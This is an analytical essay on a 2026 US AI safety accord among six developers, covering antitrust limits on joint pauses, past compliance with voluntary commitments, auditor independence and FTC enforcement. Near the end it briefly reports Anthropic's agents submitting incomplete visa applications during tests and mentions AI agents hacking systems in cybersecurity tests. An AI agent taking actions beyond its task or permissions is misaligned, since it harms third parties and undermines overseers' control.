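In 1980 a private fire-safety association considered approving plastic tubing for electrical wires in its model building code, which many states adopt as law. Makers of steel tubing recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed 394 to 390. A maker of plastic tubing sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million before tripling. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to shield the steel makers from liability. The Court accepted that private standards can benefit customers, but only if the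 procedure keeps members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. Developers of closed models could create the same problem by writing an audit that open models fail for reasons unrelated to danger.

The other case concerns companies that agree to do too little. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls, so no company had to fear that a rival would offer a cleaner car first. They settled later that year without admitting guilt and promised to stop such conduct, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The suit is still a warning to AI companies that a common standard must be a minimum. If they also agreed that no company would do more, they would be suppressing competition on safety.

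The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, a federal law on joint research and standards, offers some protection. Congress passed the original version in 1984 and extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts must judge the activities the Act covers under the rule of reason. If the participants in a joint venture notify the agencies, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only the actual loss. In the earlier example, this would reduce the damages from $600 million to $200 million.

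The accord's meetings might not qualify for the protection the law gives standards bodies. A standards body must have open procedures, a balance of interests and a right of appeal, which a private meeting of six companies would lack. The protection also covers only the organisation, not the companies that take part. The companies could instead register their work as joint research. Felstead thinks this would probably cover joint testing methods and technical benchmarks, but the law excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products.

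### Refusing to release models that fail a test

Suppose the companies promise not to release any model that fails a safety test, such as a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. This promise is a safety standard, but it also limits output because it keeps some models from customers.

How a court classifies a promise to pause could depend on who made it and to whom. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and stop work on any that fail, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) compares several versions of this idea. If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement to challenge. If the developers sign a contract with one another, a court might find it illegal *per se*. Separate contracts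 with a shared outside auditor are easier to defend, but if one company's failed test obliges the others to stop, the contracts still work much like a joint limit on output.

A cautious draft would therefore make each model's release depend only on its own test result. The companies could also cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason because college football cannot exist without common rules. They might argue that customers would not buy very powerful models without a common test. But companies already sell such models without one, and the NCAA lost the case anyway.

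Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend the promise by saying that it saves lives. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), an association had barred its members from competing on price for projects, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had decided that competition is good for customers, and a court could not accept that an industry was better off without it. AI companies therefore cannot expect to win by arguing that competition makes them careless.

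The companies would do better to argue that the test helps competition. Customers can't easily tell a careful developer from a careless one, and a common test would let them compare. The Supreme Court was open to a similar argument in *California Dental Association* (1999), where it called for a fuller inquiry into dentists' limits on advertising because those limits might have protected patients from misleading claims. If the tester is independent and the criteria are objective, the companies have a reasonable chance of getting a full hearing on a promise not to release models that fail, but they could not be confident of winning.

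### Pausing training together

A promise to stop training new models for six months is the riskiest of the four clauses, because rivals would hold back their products whether or not a model had failed a test. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that opponents could characterise even a promise to slow down as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation.

A court might be suspicious of an agreement to be careful because it can double both companies' profits, as in the two-developer game. Two companies that agreed to sell less and charge more would also earn more together, and each would be tempted to cheat. A judge could not tell from the profits alone whether the agreement had prevented accidents or exploited customers.

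Felstead points out that to make the pause reliable, the companies would need firm commitments, checks on one another and consequences for anyone who cheats. These measures would also make the pause easier to challenge under competition law, because they help to prove that an agreement exists. He allows that a court might be more lenient if a monitored test had triggered the pause, because an AI disaster would mostly harm people who never bought the product. No court has ruled on such a case.

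The FTC has treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when no agreement follows. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks about pricing that its chief executive had made on a call with investors. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. A public essay about policy is very different from an offer to raise prices, but a lawyer would notice that in both cases the company's action depends on what its rivals do.

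In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined how competition law, mainly EU law, would treat proposed forms of cooperation on AI safety. They concluded that some forms could break the law, particularly if companies exchanged sensitive information or held back products, but that careful design could reduce the risk. They wanted companies to plan for competition law from the start, so that the law would not discourage useful cooperation.

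OpenAI's charter says that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with the project and start assisting it. Felstead observes that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. Promising assistance would therefore turn a lawful decision into an agreement that a court might examine.

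### Lobbying together for a law

The companies could avoid most of these problems if a law required the pause, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy. They may also campaign for such a law together. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railways had not broken antitrust law by lobbying jointly for rules that would hurt truckers, even though they intended the harm. This protection does not cover a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit that a company files only to burden a rival.

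The steel makers in *Allied Tube* argued that they too had been lobbying, since states routinely adopted the association's code as law. The Court disagreed because the association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in its decisions. So the accord's signatories may jointly ask Congress to make a safety test compulsory, but they can't assume the same protection covers a test they write and apply themselves in the hope that Congress will adopt it.

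### Advance review and the president's signature

A company that is unsure whether a plan is legal can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter. The department may reply that it has no present intention to sue, that it might sue, or that it won't say. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter does not stop a state or a customer from suing, and the department can later change its position.

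Trump's signature on the accord gives the companies less protection than a review letter would. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their purchases to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that such approval gave them no immunity because they had not followed the procedure Congress had set for obtaining it.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president, or an official acting for him, approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But the government has to make formal findings, consult the antitrust agencies and supervise the meetings. The accord's published terms do not mention the Act.

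Trump's Justice Department is unlikely to sue over a document he signed, but a later administration might take a different view. Prosecutors usually have five years to bring criminal charges, so the administration that takes office in January 2029 could still act on an agreement from 2026. The accord itself carries little risk because each company promises to check its own models and none promises to sell less. The risk would come from what the companies agree to at later meetings.

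### The position in Europe

EU law bans agreements that restrict competition, but companies can defend any such agreement on the basis of its benefits. The agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give customers a fair share of the gain, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. Companies could therefore defend a joint pause in a way that might not be open to them in the United States, although they would find it hard to show that customers gained from waiting.

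In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in a case much like the American carmakers'. The two companies had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the cartel. European officials don't need to find a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) notes, in a discussion of pricing software, that coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information can be enough.

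### The request for an exemption

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the US government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, responded three days later that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI developer Cohere, also objected to a few companies writing the rules under a waiver.

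OpenAI did not think it needed one. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same day that the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. The talks appear to have been about cooperating on safety, not a joint slowdown, so Lehane and Amodei could both be right. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* cites a report that the three were also working on an industry standards body.

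Other current and former antitrust officials were sceptical too. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under Biden, wrote that there was no AI exemption from existing laws. Jonathan Kanter, Biden's antitrust chief at the Justice Department, said that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the department's antitrust division, said the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity guidance to deal with AI. He also offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern, but none had asked as of 17 September, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

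The companies may have approached officials after that. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a "broad" exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This would go much further than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had described. Either some companies wanted more than he had asked for in public, or Koenig's sources described the same request more broadly.

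Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, proposed a narrower measure that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. One unnamed source told Bloomberg, according to Asianet Newsable, that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill. Congress was still negotiating that bill in early December, and reports do not establish whether the proposal remains in it. The proposal would protect the first of the four clauses, which is already the safest, but as described it would not cover a pause.

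The agencies have also been slow to issue general guidance. In December 2024 they withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on cooperation among competitors. The old guidelines treated a research partnership as legally safe if at least three independent efforts could compete with it, a condition that would be hard to meet for an agreement among all the leading AI developers. The agencies asked for advice on a replacement in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity.

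They had apparently not done so by November, when experts were still asking for guidance in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked unnamed antitrust specialists whether an agreement to slow AI development needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption, and many wanted guidance or quick answers to requests for review. One warned that industries have long adopted anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought that *Professional Engineers* might prevent the agencies from weighing safety against harm to competition at all.

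### A real deterrent or an excuse?

A company can reasonably refuse to sign a pause that it could probably defend. Suppose the pause would save it $50 million in expected accident costs but carry a 5% chance of a lawsuit that costs it $2 billion. The expected legal cost is $100 million, so the company should refuse even though a lawsuit is unlikely. Anthropic's worry also predates the accord. It asked regulators in 2024 to explain what safety coordination the law permits, when it had no recent pledge to explain away.

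But companies can also use competition law as a respectable excuse for avoiding commitments they never wanted to make. Lawyers have suggested legally safer ways to cooperate, and Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver implies. Zuckerberg's objection to a common pace did not depend on the law, since he said that each lab should set its own.

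Legal risk is therefore a good explanation for why the accord includes no joint slowdown, though probably not the main one, because Trump and some of the signatories opposed a slowdown anyway. It does not explain most of the other omissions well, because each company could have promised to publish its audit results or to show its models to the government before release without limiting what its rivals could sell.

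A company that wants a joint slowdown could send the Justice Department a draft agreement and ask for a business review letter. The request would cost little compared with a training run. If the department said it might sue, the company would have evidence that the law is an obstacle. If no company ever asks, it will seem more likely that companies are using the law as an excuse.

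## Whether signed promises are kept

Ignoring the accord is not in itself illegal. The best guide to whether the six companies will keep their promises is how well companies have kept similar ones. AI developers have made such promises since 2023, and chemical firms and nuclear operators have for decades.

### The 2023 White House commitments

Sixteen companies had accepted the Biden administration's eight AI commitments by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 30 yes-or-no indicators to assess whether the companies had kept them. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. A company could earn one point each for its cybersecurity practices, for a programme to detect insiders who might steal the weights, and for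 giving access only to staff who need it.

Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 decisions each, and had to support each score with a source. They used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 76% of the decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. Of the other companies that later signed the accord, Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77%, Meta 67% and Nvidia 50%. xAI had not joined the 2023 commitments, so it has no score.

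Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports fit 17%.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, though some of the eleven hardly develop models of their own.

Companies did best on promises that required little sacrifice. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps promote their products. Fourteen got full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound, many of them because they made no models that generate either. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence that they shared non-public information with the government.

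These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, and apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence. A company that did 25 of the 30 things but wrote about only 15 of them would score 50%. It is sensible for companies to withhold some details, since a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

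The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. That would require comparing them with similar companies that did not sign, or with their own conduct before they signed. The seven companies that joined first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect the promises were closer to the first group's existing business practices. If so, the high scores of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI partly reflect what they would have done anyway.

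Repeating the study for the accord would be harder, because the signatories have not promised any public reporting. Wang and colleagues recommend that, after six months, companies publish what they have done to meet each commitment. For the accord, that would be 29 March 2027.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are easier to track because each company promised to publish its safety framework in time for a summit in Paris in February 2025. In 2025, METR, the evaluation organisation, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks. All six companies that later signed the accord were among the 12.

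xAI published its framework as a draft and promised to revise it within three months. It missed that deadline and published the revised framework in August 2025, after releasing its Grok 4 model in July. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the promise it made in Seoul. Google had labelled the March release experimental, and said it was keeping its commitments.

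A company can also change its framework after publishing it, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its pledge to pause. Anyone tracking the Seoul promises therefore has to compare versions of each framework as well as count how many have been published.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has outside experts grade developers on a wider range of safety practices. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. The institute did not grade Nvidia. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI systems that could threaten humanity.

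The index and Wang and colleagues' study rank the accord's signatories in nearly the same order, but both rely heavily on what companies disclose. The grades reflect what the experts think a careful developer should do, which is more than any company has promised, so a low grade doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Both assessments predate the accord and the safety failures of summer 2026.

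### Chemical firms without sanctions

Because American chemical plants must report their toxic releases, researchers can compare what firms promised with what their plants did. Andrew King and Michael Lenox did this for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). At the time, the programme had no explicit penalties for members that broke its codes and did not require outside checks.

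King and Lenox followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity and compared them with what they would expect from a plant of the same size in the same industry, because large plants usually pollute more and some products are dirtier to make.

The firms that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their sectors, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. One would expect this if some firms wanted the programme's good reputation, which helped protect chemical firms' share prices, without paying for cleaner plants.

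Firms chose whether to join, so members might have been slower to improve for reasons unrelated to the programme, such as older equipment. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to account for such differences in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The association began requiring outside certification in the 2000s, so both studies describe an earlier version of Responsible Care, in which members policed themselves.

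The accord adds outside auditors but, like the early programme, has no penalties.

### Nuclear operators with a regulator behind them

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that ran a nuclear plant joined. Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the industry's belief that another serious accident at any plant could close them all.

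About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. They watch people work, question managers and grade the plant. INPO keeps the grades from the public, but the chief executives of all the utilities hear them when they meet, so the head of a badly run plant is embarrassed in front of his peers.

A poor grade can also raise a utility's premiums, because the industry's insurer considers INPO's findings when it sets them. Federal law gives utilities another reason to care about one another's plants: if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, every reactor operator has to contribute.

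INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can close a plant. Rees shows how much this mattered at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's directors to change its senior management, and the company's two most senior executives left in 1988.

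Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer during the 1980s, which suggests that operators were running their plants better. INPO was not solely responsible, because the commission was also tightening its rules. Every plant belonged to the scheme, so there were no non-members for comparison.

INPO shows that a self-policing body can be effective without publishing its findings, as long as someone who can act on them sees them. Under the accord, the auditors' reports go to the company's own directors, but no insurer, regulator or rival chief executive is entitled to read them. AI developers would also find INPO hard to copy because they compete with each other. Most American utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so a manager from one company could inspect another's plant without learning anything that would help win its customers. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic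 would learn a lot about the technology Anthropic sells.

### An auditor the company chooses

The accord lets each company choose and pay its own auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the text does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She runs a firm that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may perform them, but anyone can confirm her point by reading the accord.

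An auditor has reason to please whoever hires it. If, for example, an AI company is worth $8 million in future fees to its auditor, and a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points, writing the report costs the auditor $2.4 million on average. If softening the findings carries a 5% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost the auditor $20 million in lost business elsewhere, softening them costs only $1 million on average. An honest auditor may write the critical report anyway, but a company that can choose its auditor will be tempted to hire someone else.

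The company can also influence the result by deciding what the audit covers, even if the auditor is honest. An auditor might correctly report that a company's monitoring of its released models works well, while the serious problems are in models the company is still testing. A customer who sees only that the company "passed" would be misled. Desai also warns about auditors who review controls they helped design.

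American financial auditing shows that a company can pay its auditor without making the audit worthless. Since 2002, a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, has had to appoint a listed company's auditor. The law also restricts the consulting work the auditor may sell to that company, and a public board inspects auditors. The accord's board committee could fill the same role, but the accord does not give it the power to choose the auditor.

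### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their auditors comes from pollution control in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The state required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly audit by an outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, which measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants, which they picked at random, came under new rules:

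- The plant could no longer choose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, so the plant could not reward or punish it.
- Independent engineers returned to some plants to repeat the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old system, many audit reports were false. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in factory smoke, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors had made them up.

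Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had been polluting most, which had the most to lose once the regulator received accurate figures.

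Because Duflo and colleagues chose the plants at random, the new rules are the only plausible reason for the difference between the two groups. But they introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeated measurement.

Under the accord, an outsider carries out the audit, as was already the case for both groups of plants. But the accord lacks nearly everything that made the audits in Gujarat honest.

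| Condition in the Gujarat trial | The accord's published terms |
|---|---|
| Somebody other than the plant assigns the auditor | No rule, so a company can choose its own |
| A central fund pays a fixed fee | No rule on who pays |
| Independent engineers repeat some measurements | No second check |
| Accurate auditors earn more (second year) | No such incentive |
| The law sets a numerical limit | Each company decides what its controls should do |
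| Reports go to a regulator that can punish the plant | Reports go to a committee of the company's board |

The signatories could adopt the first three conditions without a new law. They could pay into a common fund and let an independent body assign an auditor to each company and send a second team to repeat a sample of the tests. The last two conditions are harder to meet because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model behaves as its developer intends, whereas an engineer can hold a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI auditor therefore has to use more judgment, which makes it easier to bias a finding in the client's favour and harder for anyone to prove the bias.

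Some standards are starting to appear. Desai describes a joint scheme from the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, which certifies AI systems. The scheme combines a conventional review of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Frequent testing suits products that change several times a year, though participation would still be voluntary.

### When a broken promise becomes deception

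A company can break US law by misleading people about a promise, even a voluntary one. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that affects the customer's choices. A signatory that falsely tells customers it is following the accord could meet this definition.

The FTC has applied the ban to voluntary schemes before. US companies could once join the Safe Harbor programme by promising to follow European privacy principles, and the FTC brought cases against dozens that falsely claimed to be current members. In 2014 it settled with TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked certified companies every year, but according to the FTC it skipped more than 1,000 of these checks. An AI auditor that advertised a yearly review and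 did not carry it out could face a similar case.

How well the FTC could enforce the accord depends on what a company says publicly. If a company announced that an independent auditor reviews its controls but had not hired one, the FTC would have a strong case. If it had hired a lenient auditor, the announcement would be literally true, and the FTC would have to show that it misled customers about how thorough the review was. A company that said nothing about its audit would be the hardest to pursue. The law may therefore encourage companies to keep their public statements vague, which would make it even harder for outsiders to check whether they are keeping the accord.

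The penalties also come late, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek more than $50,000 for each violation if the company breaks it. In *AMG Capital Management* (2021), the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of recovering money for customers. Facebook, now Meta, settled FTC charges in 2012 that it had misled users about their privacy. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken the resulting order.

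State attorneys general can also act on false claims under their own consumer-protection laws. On 14 October 2026, a group of them sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Investors can sue a listed company over false statements that affected its share price. Such lawsuits matter more if the FTC is reluctant to act against companies over an accord that the president signed.

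### The FTC investigation

An FTC official told Reuters on 30 September, the day after the signing, that the agency was investigating AI developers. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena an agency can use to gather evidence before deciding whether to sue. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that each was more than 50 pages long and covered records of security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Her source, an unnamed person familiar with the matter, said the FTC also planned to compel top executives to testify.

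In a deception case, investigators might use incident records and marketing materials to compare what a company told customers about safety with what its staff knew at the time. The accord would be of little use in a case about the summer's incidents, which happened before the companies signed it, but earlier promises could matter, including the 2023 commitments and the companies' own safety frameworks.

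The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has broken no promise. It has to show that a practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* notes that the agency has used its powers against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to protect consumers' data. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable when AI agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone. But if a model breaks into another company's systems and no consumer loses anything, the FTC may struggle to show the harm the law requires.

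A subpoena gives the FTC access to internal records that neither Wang and colleagues nor the accord's auditors can demand. The threat of one also gives a company a reason to keep its public claims accurate. A subpoena is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump said he had formed the Super Intelligence Force after the accord, but its announced duties did not include enforcing the pledge. Jay Clayton leads the group. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* lists the other members as Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal government's personnel office. Ferguson is the only one of the four whose agency can sue a company for misleading its customers.

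The group soon had to respond to a new incident. MeriTalk (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton, who wanted the public to know that the government was "the cop on the beat", said officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the organisations affected, fix their systems and prevent it from happening again.

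The legal power behind this policing is less clear. Curi reported that the group had announced an industry-wide mandate for companies to notify those affected and repair the damage as soon as an incident occurs. But MeriTalk reported that on 17 October the group was still considering mandatory reporting requirements and developing a process for them. Companies can be swayed by an instruction from senior officials even if no law requires them to follow it, particularly if they sell to the government or need its permission to export. A company that refused could still challenge the officials to name the law it had broken.

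Clayton also said that the government's approach built on the accord and that it now had to ensure the commitments led to action. If the group's 120 days to report began on 4 October, its recommendations are due on 1 February 2027, the day after the last deadline the signatories accepted in December.

### What outsiders can check on each deadline

Members of the group met the six companies on 3 December and agreed dates for parts of the accord. Reuters quotes much of the White House statement, and *EUA* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco, gives further details. The statement names SpaceX, xAI's parent, as the sixth company.

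| Deadline | What the companies agreed to | What a reader could check | What could remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names the team and its head | Whether the team can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company or the auditor confirms the contract | The fee, the scope and any other business between them |
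| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Whether it has appeared, and whether it has dates and measurable steps | Whether the company is keeping to it |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for controls | Whether the company has published them | Their content, if it has not |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Who sits on the committee and whether the company confirms a meeting | What the directors read and decided |

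The roadmap is the only item the companies agreed to announce. By 1 January anyone should be able to count how many of the six have published one. A company could keep its promises on the other four items without telling the public. The listed companies' filings may help readers check the last of these, because they normally name the directors who sit on board committees.

The roadmap is also a weaker promise than it sounds. In September the companies said they were committed to implementing controls on what their models do, and in December they agreed to announce a plan for implementing them. Some of those controls already existed, so a roadmap that separated the controls already in use from those still planned would show how much of the accord was new.

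Companies are to hire their auditors by the end of December but do not need minimum standards for their controls until a month later, so an auditor may sign a contract before anyone has written down what it will check. The board committees might not meet until the end of January. Unless a committee is already at work, managers will probably choose the auditor, which the rules for financial audits are meant to prevent.

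Folha de Pernambuco reports that the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for auditing standards. The forum could help them agree on one minimum standard for their controls instead of six. But at the end of 2024, its six members did not include Nvidia or xAI, which signed the accord, and did include Microsoft and Amazon, which did not. If Nvidia or xAI has not joined since, it would have to accept standards from a body in which it has no vote, or write its own.

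The reported milestones do not include a date for the first audit report or for finishing the controls, so a company could meet every deadline by the end of January before an auditor had tested anything. More informative evidence would come later in 2027 if a company disclosed a fault its auditor had found, said what it had done about it, and let the auditor confirm the repair.
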